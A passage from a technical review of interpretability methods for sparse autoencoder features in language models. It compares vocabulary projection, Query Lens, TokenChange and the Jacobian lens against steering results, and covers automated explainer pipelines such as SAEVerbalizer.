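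### How many features have a coherent token list

Liu and Deng tried to measure how common coherent lists are, using only the model's and the autoencoder's weights. They started with 23 candidate statistics and kept three that overlapped only moderately:

- *Spelling similarity* compares the top ten tokens in pairs. It counts the single-character edits needed to turn one token into the other, divides by the length of the longer token, and subtracts the result from 1. "http" and "https" score 0.8.
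- *Embedding similarity* is the average cosine similarity between the model's own vectors for the top ten tokens. It can recognize related words with different spellings.
- *Top-100 entropy* applies a softmax to the 100 highest logits and measures how evenly the resulting probability is spread. It is zero if one token takes everything and about 4.6 if all 100 share equally.

A feature counts as "semantic" if both of its similarities are above their cutoffs and its entropy is below its cutoff. None of these statistics has a natural dividing line, so Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the statistic's median in one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and used the same cutoffs for every other layer. Averaged across layers, 24.0% of features were semantic in Gemma 2 2B, 25.6% in Gemma 2 9B and 20.8% in Llama 3.1 8B.

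The pass rate of about a quarter depends on the choice of cutoffs, so it isn't an estimate of how many features are meaningful. With cutoffs at the median, exactly half the features in the reference layer pass each test, whether they are meaningful or not. The share that passes all three would be 12.5% if the tests were unrelated and 50% if they were identical, so the result for that layer depends on how strongly the tests are correlated. Moving the cutoffs from the 25th to the 75th percentile lowers the average pass rate for Gemma 2 9B from 50.5% to 10.0%. The cutoffs also differ between models. For embedding similarity, the cutoff is 0.33 in Gemma 2 9B but 0.09 in Llama, so comparing pass rates doesn't show which model has more coherent features.

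The words "tea", "coffee" and "soda" have an average spelling similarity of 0.194, almost equal to the cutoff of 0.195 for Gemma 2 9B, so the spelling test does not require ten variants of one word. The entropy test depends on normalizing the decoder direction, which enlarges every logit and makes the softmax much more peaked. Liu and Deng note that without this step nearly all features have entropy close to the maximum.

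All three tests use only the promoted end of the profile, so they would miss most suppression features. They would probably also miss a partition feature such as 4467, which has a clear effect on the vocabulary but no theme in its top ten tokens.

To check the labels, Liu and Deng gave another language model, Llama 3 70B, the top five tokens of each sampled feature and asked whether they expressed one coherent meaning. The sample from each sampled layer contained 1,000 features that had passed all three tests and 1,000 that had failed all three. Agreement between the labels and Llama's answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is high, but the sample left out every feature that passed one or two tests, and those are the most likely to cause disagreement. Llama also classified 7% to 14% of the failed features as coherent, depending on which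 model the features came from. Its input included only the tokens, so its answers could confirm that a list made sense but not that the feature affected those tokens.

Liu and Deng's ablation experiment, described earlier, addresses that last point. They tested up to 100 semantic features in each of eight layers in Gemma 2 9B and eight in Llama, using features that had failed all three tests as controls. Removing the semantic feature changed the logit of its top token more than removing the control did in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. In Llama, the median change grew from 1.2 at layer 16 to 4.6 at layer 30, while the median for controls stayed around 0.1.

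These results are only weak evidence that features without a coherent list have little effect on the output. Liu and Deng matched the pairs on the length of the decoder direction but not on activation. They tested each pair on the passage that most activates the semantic feature, where the control only had to be active, so the experiment probably removed a much smaller vector for the control. The choice of token also favoured the semantic feature.

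### Depth and tied embeddings

How pass rates change with depth is more reliable than their level. When Liu and Deng varied the cutoffs between the 25th and 75th percentiles, the ranking of layers by pass rate stayed close to the original (rank correlation of at least 0.95 in all three models). In both Gemma models, the pass rate is high in the first layers, drops in the middle and rises again toward the end. In Llama, it starts near zero and rises to over 50% in the final layer.

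Liu and Deng attribute the difference to the embeddings, which are tied to the unembeddings in Gemma but not in Llama. A feature in an early layer often represents the token the model has just read. In Gemma, projecting such a feature through the unembedding returns that token, so the list looks coherent even though it describes the input. In Llama, the same projection gives nothing recognizable, because the unembedding matrix has no particular relation to the embedding matrix. When Liu and Deng compared Llama's encoder directions with its input embeddings, the pattern reversed, with a very high pass rate in the first layers and a negligible one after the first third of the model.

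On this account, the left arm of Gemma's U consists largely of features that recognize tokens, and only the right arm consists of features that predict them. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supports this with results on the simplest features, those that respond to one word and its variants. In GPT-2 small, which also has tied embeddings, 89% of these features had the word that activates them as the top token in their vocabulary projection, compared with 12% of other features. 91% of the single-word features were in the first layer.

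Their strict definition picks out only 364 of the model's 294,912 features, so single-token features are an extreme case and can't make up the whole left arm. But they show that the token list of a feature in an early layer may be a poor guide to its effect on the output. When Cho and colleagues removed single-token features from Gemma 2 2B, the corresponding token's logit fell by an average of 0.02 for features in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 for those in the last quarter. Removing the early ones mainly disturbed later layers.

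The contrast between Gemma and Llama may not be due to the embeddings alone, because Liu and Deng also used different autoencoders, Gemma Scope for one and Llama Scope for the other. Cho and colleagues found that how an autoencoder is trained matters even when the model stays the same. On two Gemma models, they matched features for the same token from two families of autoencoders, and the effect of removing a feature on later layers depended on which family it came from. Comparing tied and untied models with identically trained autoencoders would settle whether the embeddings explain the contrast.

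The rise toward the final layers also appears in other work. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) examined features that respond to a single language. Features in shallow layers promoted generic tokens or a mixture of languages, while those in deeper layers increasingly promoted coherent vocabulary in that language.

### What features without a token profile may do

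A feature whose token list has no clear meaning may be noise. It may also do something other than promote particular tokens, or affect tokens only after later layers transform its output. The projection does not include those layers.

A feature may serve to direct attention. In each attention head, the current position produces a *query* vector and every available position produces a *key* vector, and the head takes most of its information from the positions whose keys best match the query. A feature that adds a suitable vector to the residual stream can therefore change which positions the next layer attends to, or how much attention its own position receives.

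Liu and Deng tested for this by multiplying decoder directions by the next layer's query and key matrices instead of the unembedding. For features $i$ and $j$ and one attention head, this gives a query vector $\mathbf{q}_i$, a key vector $\mathbf{k}_j$ and a score

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the two vectors. A softmax over all $j$ turns the scores into the share of attention that feature $i$ would give each other feature. They call a feature a *query specialist* if, in at least one head, it gives over 95% of its attention to just ten features. A *key hub* is a feature that receives more than 25% on average from the ten features that attend to it most.

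| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

Like the earlier shares, these depend on the cutoffs. The calculation also makes each feature compete with the entire dictionary (16,384 features in Gemma and 32,768 in Llama), although at most a few hundred might be active at once on real text. Llama's larger dictionary makes the competition harder, which may partly explain its low numbers.

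Removing the features on real text changed attention in the predicted heads. For query specialists, the shift in which positions the head attended to was typically around 100 times larger than for a control feature. For key hubs, the change was 9 to 37 times larger than for a control, but the average attention from later positions still changed by only about 0.1 percentage points. Liu and Deng again matched the controls on decoder length but not on activation, which weakens the comparison.

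A feature can both direct attention and promote tokens. In Gemma, features without a coherent token list tend to have higher attention scores than features with one, and they make up most of the highest-scoring features, but the two groups' scores overlap heavily. The relation reverses in the early layers of Llama, where features that recognize input tokens can have higher attention scores than the rest. A missing token profile is therefore only weak evidence that a feature works through attention.

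Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in layer 4 of GPT-2 medium whose effect would not show in its list of promoted tokens. The neuron increases one layer 5 head's attention to the first token of the text. Attention heads often attend to that token when they have no useful function to perform, since in most heads it contributes very little. By increasing this attention, the neuron in effect switches the head off.

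Other features track position. Sun and colleagues studied *dense* features, which are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, in Gemma 2 2B and found that some track the distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. The sentence and paragraph trackers are mostly found before layer 10. The paragraph trackers did not respond to extra line breaks inserted by the researchers, so they seem to follow real changes of paragraph rather than formatting. Position helps predict a full stop, for example, but it doesn't make a fixed set of words more likely.

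In the middle layers, Sun and colleagues found dense features whose meaning seems to change from one text to the next. They come in pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions, so one promotes roughly what the other suppresses. One pair in layer 12 appeared to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering with such a pair moved the continuation toward the matching topic in that text. A language model judging the results found 2% to 5% of them unclear when given examples from the same text, and 53% to 80% when given examples from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that these features work like registers that hold whichever idea is current. If so, no single token list could describe such a feature, but Sun and colleagues can't rule out a constant meaning too abstract to name.

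Hoang and Chatterjee (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, draw a related distinction between value-like features, which are tied to fixed information such as facts, and pointer-like features, whose operation depends on context. They removed each feature in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. The changes were usually diffuse for pointer-like features and more structured for value-like ones. But even the effects of value-like features typically varied along several directions, and few features of any kind had one consistent effect.

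The last group writes to directions of the residual stream that contribute little to the unembedding matrix's output. The matrix stretches some directions much more than others, and a *singular value* decomposition lists these directions with their stretch factors. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) found that in GPT-2 small the factors drop almost to zero for roughly the last dozen of the 768 directions. The entropy neurons described earlier, which change the model's confidence through the final normalization, write almost entirely to those directions.

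To confirm the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average value and measured the change in the model's prediction error. They then repeated this while holding the scale of the final normalization fixed. For 100 random neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, holding the scale fixed removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all.

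Sun and colleagues found autoencoder features of the same kind in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. Only 0.4% of the layer's features have a substantial part of their encoder direction in the ten least-stretched directions, but these make up 40% of its dense features. Removing one of them, feature 14325, disproportionately affected how spread out the model's predictions were, and the effect shrank when the researchers froze the normalization.

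Dashboards show a top-ten token list even for features with almost no direct effect on the logits. The tokens are typically glitch tokens with no common theme, and their values may not look unusually small if the software normalizes the decoder direction first. A list full of glitch tokens is a reason to check whether the feature affects the model's confidence instead of promoting particular tokens.

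Some of these features barely changed the spread of predictions when Sun and colleagues removed them. The researchers suggest that these features may be involved in making heads attend to the first token. That would fit with *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024), which found that models rely on signals in the least-stretched directions for this behaviour. More than half of the dense features Sun and colleagues examined remain unexplained.

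## Effects that pass through later layers

The vocabulary projection leaves out a feature's indirect effect, which passes through later layers. A feature in layer 3 of a 26-layer model has 23 layers after it, and it may change the output of each one. The *total effect* includes all of these changes. It can be much larger than the direct effect and can promote different tokens.

### Writing the total effect as a product

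Each attention or MLP block adds its output $R(\mathbf{x})$ to the stream $\mathbf{x}$. Suppose a feature changes the stream by a small vector $\boldsymbol{\delta}$. The block's output then changes by about $J\boldsymbol{\delta}$, where $J$ is the block's *Jacobian*, a grid of rates of change. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is how much the block's $i$-th output number changes per unit of change in its $j$-th input number. After the block, the stream has changed by

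$$\boldsymbol{\delta} + J\boldsymbol{\delta} = (I + J)\,\boldsymbol{\delta}$$

where the identity matrix $I$ leaves a vector as it is. The same rule applies at every later block, so the changes multiply. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, use this to write the effect of a feature in layer $l$ of an $L$-layer model:

$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{z}}{\partial a} = W_U\left[\prod_{k=l+1}^{L}\big(I + J^k_{\text{MLP}}\big)\big(I + J^k_{\text{attn}}\big)\right]\mathbf{d}$$

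The left side is the change in the logits per unit of the feature's activation $a$, and the factors for later layers stand further to the left. The formula omits the final normalization. With only two blocks after the feature, the product in brackets is

$$(I + J_2)(I + J_1) = I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2J_1$$

The four terms correspond to four routes to the output: past both blocks, through the first only, through the second only, and through both. The number of routes doubles with every block, so a feature four layers (eight blocks) from the output has 256. The vocabulary projection keeps only the $I$ term, which gives $W_U\mathbf{d}$. *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen et al., 2026) splits a whole model into paths in a similar way, and the logit lens is a special case of that method too.

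In the earlier example, a feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) had a logit weight of 0.7 for "tea" and 0.4 for "coffee". If a later layer adds the second coordinate to the first, the direction becomes (1.4, 0.8), and the weights rise to 0.78 for "tea" and 1.04 for "coffee". Projecting the original direction still ranks "tea" first, but the feature now promotes "coffee" more.

A feature's direct effect, given by the identity term, is the same in every text. Its total effect can vary because the Jacobians of later blocks depend on what else is in the residual stream. Attention also carries the feature's effect to later positions in the text, which the direct path does not reach.

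### Four ways to include later layers

For one token in one context, we could plot the token's logit against the feature's activation. Later layers make this graph a curve. Lee and colleagues compare four methods by how they approximate the curve.

| Method | What goes in | What it computes | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned lens | the decoder direction and a trained map for its layer | the slope of a straight line that replaces the curve | the map comes from whole activations, not single directions |
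| Zeroing | text | normal logits minus logits with the feature at zero | no effect wherever the feature is already inactive |
| TokenChange | text and a clamp value | logits with the feature clamped minus normal logits | the result depends on the clamp value |
| Query Lens | the decoder direction and text | the slope of the true curve at the normal activation | holds only for small changes, and gets noisy over many layers |

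Belrose and colleagues introduced the *tuned lens*, a correction to the logit lens. For each layer, they train a matrix $A$ and an offset $\mathbf{b}$ that transform the stream so that the unembedding can decode it into the model's final prediction. Applied to a feature, the lens gives $W_U(A\mathbf{d} + \mathbf{b})$.

TokenChange needs no training and no derivatives. Gur-Arieh and colleagues run it as follows:

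1. Take 32 random passages of 32 tokens each from the Pile, a public text corpus, run the model on them and record the logits at every position.
2. Run the model again with the feature clamped to a value $m$, and record the new logits.
3. For each token in the vocabulary, average the change in its logit over all 1,024 positions.
4. Sort the tokens by this average and keep the 20 at each end.

They call TokenChange causal and the vocabulary projection merely correlative. The projection also measures a causal contribution, but only along one route, the direct path to the output.

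Zeroing a feature makes the same kind of comparison in the other direction. It keeps the feature's natural scale, so there is no clamp value to choose, but it can only measure a feature that is active. Lee and colleagues used 32,768 tokens from the Pile. In a sample that size, feature 9007 of GPT-2 small, which is active on about one token in 320, would be active roughly 100 times. A feature active on one token in 100,000 would probably never be active.

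Query Lens evaluates the full product of Jacobians on the same text. It inserts the decoder direction whether or not the feature is active, so it also works for features that rarely activate. Building the product as a matrix would be slow, but the method only requires multiplying it by one vector. Automatic differentiation, the technique that computes gradients in training, can do this with about as much compute as an ordinary pass through the later layers.

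### How well the lists match steering

Lee and colleagues tested the methods on GPT-2 small, Gemma 3 270M, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen 3 1.7B. They sampled 100 features from each of GPT-2's 12 layers and 100 from each of four layers in each of the other three models, 2,400 in all. The GPT-2 and Qwen autoencoders were TopK designs with about 32,000 features, and the Gemma autoencoders were JumpReLU designs from Gemma Scope 2 with about 65,000.

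To find out which tokens a feature actually promotes, they steered with it after 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that". For each feature, they chose two steering strengths, which shifted the next-token probabilities from their unsteered values by KL divergences of 0.25 and 0.5. They ranked the whole vocabulary by probability before and after steering, then took the 25 tokens whose rank rose most on average across openings and strengths. The *output token overlap* is the share of those 25 tokens that also appear in a method's top 25.

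| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen 3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary projection | 12.6% | 6.1% | 7.8% | 8.3% |
| Tuned lens | 12.0% | 5.4% | 7.8% | 8.1% |
| Zeroing | 5.7% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| TokenChange, clamp 1 | 13.6% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 8.1% |
| TokenChange, clamp 5 | 13.1% | 8.9% | 8.1% | 8.8% |
| TokenChange, clamp 10 | 12.7% | 9.7% | 8.4% | 8.9% |
| Query Lens | 15.2% | 10.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% |

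Query Lens scores highest on all four models. Its 95% confidence interval overlaps the projection's on Gemma 3 1B and Qwen, but not on GPT-2 small or Gemma 3 270M. It also scores highest with five other autoencoders, though on Gemma 3 4B it beats the projection by less than one percentage point.

TokenChange scores close to Query Lens, and outside GPT-2 the confidence intervals of Query Lens and the best TokenChange setting overlap. The comparison may also be unfair to TokenChange. Its best clamp value is 1 in GPT-2 and 10 in the other three models, which is unsurprising because activation units differ between autoencoders. In both Gemma models, the score was still rising at 10, the highest value tried. TokenChange had to use one value for all features, while the steering test adjusts the strength for each one. With the same adjustment, TokenChange might match or beat Query Lens, because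 it would then measure almost the same thing as the test.

TokenChange did score slightly higher in one further test, by 7.5% to 6.9%. The test used a *transcoder*, a sparse dictionary that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, for Qwen 3 4B. The vocabulary projection scored only 1.3% there, so for some dictionaries the later layers account for most of what a list can capture.

The tuned lens never beats the plain projection. It does work well on whole activations, its original use, where it brought predictions 42% closer to the model's final output in GPT-2 and 68% to 76% closer in the other three models. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the lens being trained on activations, which are dense mixtures of many features, and then used on single decoder directions, which have a different length and structure.

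Another explanation comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models. They found that in the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix is effectively the identity, and nearly all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from the offset $\mathbf{b}$. The offset is the same for every feature, so it can't help distinguish them. If the smaller models behave similarly, the tuned lens would give early features the ordinary projection plus a constant, which fits the nearly equal scores.

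Lee and colleagues also asked a language model to rate each list from 0 to 10 for how well its tokens fit a single theme. The average rating rose from 4.9 with the projection to 6.0 with Query Lens in GPT-2 small, and from 5.1 to 7.0 in Qwen. In Qwen, coherence improved more than overlap did, so a list that reads better is not necessarily much better at predicting the effects of steering.

### Why the overlap is so low

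Even the best score, 15.2%, means Query Lens finds fewer than four of the 25 tokens that steering raises most, while the projection finds about three. The improvement is about a third of a token per feature in Gemma 3 1B and about a quarter in Qwen. These scores are still far above chance, since 25 tokens picked at random from GPT-2's vocabulary would overlap by 0.05% on average.

The measure probably accounts for part of the shortfall. It scores tokens by how many ranks they climb, so the target set favours tokens that start near the bottom. In GPT-2, a token that rises from 40,000th place to 5,000th gains 70 percentile points, though the model will still almost never produce it. A token that rises from 300th to first gains only 0.6 points and is unlikely to enter the target set, even if it now dominates the steered text. All the methods in the table rank tokens by logits instead. The same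 logit increase moves a token past thousands of others where logits are close together, but past only a few at the top.

TokenChange supports this suspicion. It measures logit changes from actual interventions, yet its overlap is never above 14%, so even a perfect list of logit changes might score poorly. The evidence isn't decisive, because TokenChange used different text and different strengths from the steering test. One could measure a perfect list's score directly by ranking tokens by their average logit change in the steering runs themselves and counting how many of the 25 targets are in that list. Lee and colleagues don't report this score.

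The cutoff of 25 also lowers the measured overlap for features that promote large groups of tokens. If a feature raised all of GPT-2's 1,691 digit tokens about equally, two methods could each list 25 digit tokens and describe the feature correctly, yet share only 1.5% of their entries.

The top of each list may be much more reliable than the average suggests. When Lee and colleagues cut the lists from 25 tokens to five, the overlap for Query Lens in GPT-2 fell only from 15.2% to 12.5%. They describe the target as staying at 25 tokens, which would mean that about three of the first five tokens were correct and the next twenty added less than one more. In Gemma 3 270M, one or two of the first five would be correct on the same assumption. If the target instead shrank with the list, the hit rate for the first five tokens in GPT-2 would be only about 13%.

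So the low figures show that none of the methods here can predict in detail which tokens steering will affect. They don't show that token lists usually misidentify a feature's theme.

### Distance from the output

All the methods do worse on features further from the output, but the projection declines the most. Lee and colleagues examined this more closely in Gemma 3 1B, using a smaller autoencoder of about 16,000 features and testing 100 features from each of four layers. They added a simplified version of Query Lens, $I + \sum_k J^k$, which includes each later block's direct response to the feature but ignores how that response affects the blocks after it.

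| Layer (of 26) | Projection | Simplified | Full product | Relative variance, simplified | Relative variance, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| 13 | 3.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 17 | 15.4% | 17.4% | 16.1% | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| 22 | 18.3% | 17.6% | 15.6% | 0.13 | 0.20 |

At layer 7, the projection finds an average of 0.25 tokens, and including the later layers raises this to just over one. At layer 22, the projection is the best of the three methods. The samples are small, so its narrow lead over the simplified version could be due to chance, but correcting for later layers doesn't always help.

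The last two columns suggest why. Relative variance measures how much the computed effect changes from one context to another, with 0 meaning no change. The full product multiplies many context-dependent matrices, which compounds the variation, while the simplified version only adds them. Near the output, the later layers contribute little, and the extra noise outweighs their contribution. Choosing the best of the three methods for each feature would raise the overlap to 5.9% at layer 7 and 21.3% at layer 22, but this requires knowing in advance which method is best. Lee and colleagues leave a practical rule for future work.

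A relative variance of 0.89 means that the average effect accounts for only 11% of the typical squared size of the effect in a single context. For features that far from the output, one list of promoted tokens describes an average that may not resemble the feature's effect in any particular sentence. The variance includes differences in how strong the effect is as well as in which tokens it affects, so the lists may vary less than this number suggests.

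The average is at least reproducible. In GPT-2 small, 89% of the tokens that appeared in any of three Query Lens lists, each computed from a separate sample of text, appeared in all three.

Lee and colleagues also propose that each later layer takes in features through its own small subspace of the residual stream, which they call a channel. For every pair of layers in GPT-2 small, they fitted a map of rank 64 (out of a possible 768) from decoder directions to the later layer's reaction. On held-out features, the maps explained 57% of the reaction's squared size. Maps into the same layer overlapped by 0.57 on average, compared with 0.15 for maps into different layers.

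The first result suggests that layers react to a limited part of a feature. The second is weaker evidence because the overlap compares the spaces the reactions lie in, which is what a layer writes, while the hypothesis concerns what it reads. Also, all the maps into one layer approximate the same Jacobian, so they should be similar whether or not channels exist.

### Tracing a feature back to its input

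Query Lens applies the same product in the other direction, from the feature back to the embeddings. It multiplies the feature's encoder direction by the Jacobians of the earlier layers, which gives the change to the input embedding that would most increase the feature's activation. Because inputs are whole tokens, it then finds the replacement token for which the difference between the new and current embeddings is closest to that direction.

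To score these lists, Lee and colleagues collected at least 20 sentences that activate each feature and noted the most strongly activating token in each sentence. The *input token overlap* is the share of these tokens that appear in the method's top 25. The baseline skips the earlier layers and compares the encoder direction with the embeddings.

| Model | Direct comparison | Query Lens |
|---|---|---|
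| GPT-2 small | 7.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.7% | 21.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.7% | 14.1% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 1.9% | 21.7% |

These gains are much larger than those on the output side, but the scores on the two sides aren't directly comparable because many features activate on only a few distinct tokens, and it is easier to cover a few tokens with 25 guesses than to cover 25. The input overlap is lower in later layers, where more of the model lies between the feature and the input text.

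An encoder-side list can't replace a list of promoted tokens, because its output overlap is 2.0% in GPT-2 small and 0.6% in Qwen, well below that of the ordinary projection.

### The Jacobian lens

Query Lens needs a new computation through the model for each feature. The *Jacobian lens*, from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, computes one matrix per layer and reuses it:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

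Here $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The average is over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, all positions $t$, and all positions $t' \geq t$. A feature's profile is $W_U J_\ell\,\mathbf{d}$ up to normalization, which takes one more matrix multiplication than the vocabulary projection.

Fitting the lens takes the most compute. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), each passage requires one forward pass and as many backward passes as the residual stream has coordinates, but the fitting is done only once per model. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that a lens fitted on just 10 passages recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better than the logit lens and the tuned lens. The public Hugging Face collection *jacobian lens* has fitted lenses for specific models.

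Multiplication is linear, so averaging Query Lens results over many contexts gives the same answer as averaging the Jacobians first, provided the texts and positions match. The main difference is that the Jacobian lens includes effects on later positions, so its lists contain words the model might output at some point as well as words it is about to output. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the Jacobian lens to compare directions, ranking tokens by how well they match a single vector.

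Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues applied the lens to the decoder directions of autoencoder features and measured the kurtosis of each resulting profile. One feature in the middle of the model has higher kurtosis than 99.9% of the others. Its top tokens are forms of "limit" in several languages, and it activates on phrases such as "strictly positive", where the model is not about to output "limit". Most profiles have no such peak. For a feature that represents the loop variable in a countdown loop and another that represents the first digit of a page range, the lens gave tokens unrelated to the features' apparent meaning.

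Excluding features that simply predict the next token, at most about 15% of the dictionary in any layer passed the kurtosis cutoff. The exact share depends on the cutoff, but the result suggests that many features lack a meaningful token list even after a correction for later layers, so the projection's failure to account for those layers isn't the only reason that lists are often unreadable. Kurtosis doesn't measure whether steering promotes the tokens in a list.

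The lens also gives noisy results in roughly the first third of the layers, where the projection most needs correcting. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues can't tell whether the lens fails there or whether those layers hold little that could be put into words. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) suggests that the lens is at fault, because the error from replacing many nonlinear layers with one matrix grows with the number of layers replaced.

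Averaging causes errors of its own. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show that for a direction $\mathbf{d}$ of length 1,

$$\lVert J_\ell\,\mathbf{d}\rVert = a\,\rho_\tau\,\rho_c$$

where $a$ is the average size of the model's response to the direction. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the response is across later positions ($\rho_\tau$) and across contexts ($\rho_c$). A feature that strongly raises a token in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half has a large $a$, but its effect on that token averages to zero. The dense features whose meaning seems to change from one text to the next may be like this. The high relative variance in the early layers of Gemma 3 1B is a sign of the same problem.

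Several variants are meant to widen what the lens can detect. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses for responses that alternate from one position to the next, which cancel out in the ordinary average. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the R-Lens, a version by Blank et al., limits the build-up of error in the backward pass and gives cleaner results in earlier layers. Both still average over contexts, so a feature whose effect reverses from one text to another would need a separate list of tokens for each kind of text.

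## Turning token lists into written descriptions, and testing them

A list of promoted tokens may be enough for someone studying a single feature, but an autoencoder can have more than 100,000 features, too many for anyone to read every list. Researchers therefore give the evidence about each feature to a language model, the *explainer model*, which writes a phrase or sentence describing the feature. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) trace this approach to a 2023 project in which GPT-4 explained the neurons of GPT-2.

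A program collects evidence about a feature and puts it into a prompt for an explainer model, whose answer becomes the description. Methods differ mainly in the evidence they use.

### Evidence and prompts

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare three kinds of evidence, with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the explainer.

| Method | What the explainer model receives |
|---|---|
| MaxAct | the five passages that most activate the feature, with each token's activation |
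| VocabProj | the top 50 and bottom 50 tokens of the vocabulary projection |
| TokenChange | the 20 tokens at each end of the list after clamping the feature on 32 random passages |

For autoencoder features, they took the MaxAct descriptions from Neuronpedia, after checking on 1,080 features that descriptions they generated themselves scored about the same.

The prompt for the two token methods describes the tokens as related to "a specific vector" and notes that some may be noise, such as programming jargon. It asks for one specific sentence about the theme that the most relevant tokens share. It doesn't distinguish the tokens the feature promotes from those it suppresses, a simplification that Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge. This could matter for a feature like 2896 in GPT-2 small, which promotes titles such as "Mr" and suppresses words associated with women. An explainer given both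 groups in one list might answer "gender", which is correct but doesn't indicate which way steering would push the text.

There are two ways to combine the methods. *Ensemble Raw* puts all the evidence into one prompt and gets one description. *Ensemble Concat* generates a description from each kind of evidence and joins them end to end. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also had a language model summarize the separate descriptions, but the summaries did worse in every case.

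The research group EleutherAI had already tried adding promoted tokens to the prompt in a pipeline it released in July 2024. Its explainer receives passages in which double angle brackets mark the activating tokens. The prompt can also include the top tokens of the feature's vocabulary projection. The explainer looks for patterns in the activating tokens and their surroundings, lists the promoted tokens, and then writes its explanation.

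EleutherAI found that this and other extra information did not significantly improve scores and often made explanations vaguer. But the scores measured only how well an explanation predicts which text activates the feature, so a correct statement about the model's output earned no credit. In *detection*, a language model reads an explanation and picks out the passages that should activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether those are the activating ones.

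One feature of a Pythia model shows what these scores fail to measure. It activates on function words and punctuation marks, and the explainer found no clear pattern in them. Its top promoted tokens were " her", " she", " herself" and similar words, and the explainer revised its answer to mention female pronouns. EleutherAI's own explanation is that the feature promotes gendered pronouns. To do well at detection with that explanation, the scoring model would have to predict where Pythia was about to produce such a pronoun.

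The same limitation affects a later comparison, *automating interpretability with agents 2*. It gave an agent tools to test hypotheses and steer the model, and compared the results with those of Delphi, EleutherAI's library for explaining features from activating examples. The agent matched Delphi's scores, and human experts using all of Neuronpedia's tools scored lower than both.

Neuronpedia hosts explanations from several methods and labels each one with the method and model that produced it. An older page for a Gemma 2B feature has an explanation labeled "oai_token-act-pair · gpt-3.5-turbo". The first part refers to OpenAI's format, which pairs each token of an activating passage with its activation and includes no promoted tokens. The newer method mentioned earlier adds the feature's top ten logits. Readers can therefore tell from the label whether an explanation could have used the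 tokens the feature promotes.

### Generating a description from the decoder direction

A description can also come straight from the decoder direction, without a token list. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, add the direction to a language model's residual stream and train the model to write the matching description. The prompt is the same for every feature. At one layer, and at several positions $s$ in the prompt, they replace the residual stream vector $\mathbf{h}_s$ with

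$$\mathbf{h}'_s = \mathbf{h}_s + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert}$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the original vectors at those positions, and $\alpha$ sets the relative strength and is normally 0.2. Training changes only the parts of the model after this layer, so the decoder direction keeps its relation to the activations that the autoencoder learned from.

The training data are pairs of decoder directions and Neuronpedia descriptions, up to 48,000 per autoencoder, which a language model had filtered for quality. A language model also judged whether the descriptions generated for unseen features agreed with Neuronpedia's. On a general sample of features that passed the same filter, 52.3% of the descriptions agreed in the best configuration, at layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B. The rate was 1.6% before training and 36.4% after training on 1,500 pairs.

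The trained model also worked on a second, smaller dictionary for the same layer without further training, with 64.4% agreement. When Meng and colleagues added two directions at once, the description often combined their meanings. For example, adding a feature for love and enthusiasm together with one for coffee gave "love of coffee".

Agreement was lower in later layers, falling from 48.1% at layer 16 of the 27B model to 24.5% at layer 53 with 12,000 training pairs. Meng and colleagues suggest that this is because fewer layers remain to process the added direction, though each layer also has a different autoencoder. The vocabulary projection works best near the output, so the two methods might complement each other.

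The method trains a model to infer from a feature's decoder direction what activates the feature, because the Neuronpedia descriptions used for training summarize activating passages. The model's descriptions are therefore largely input-centric. Meng and colleagues did not compare these descriptions with text generated under steering.

Agreement with Neuronpedia is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. Neuronpedia's description of one feature is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model's is "forever". The most strongly activating token was "forever" in every passage inspected, so the trained model's description was more precise.

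### The input test and the output test

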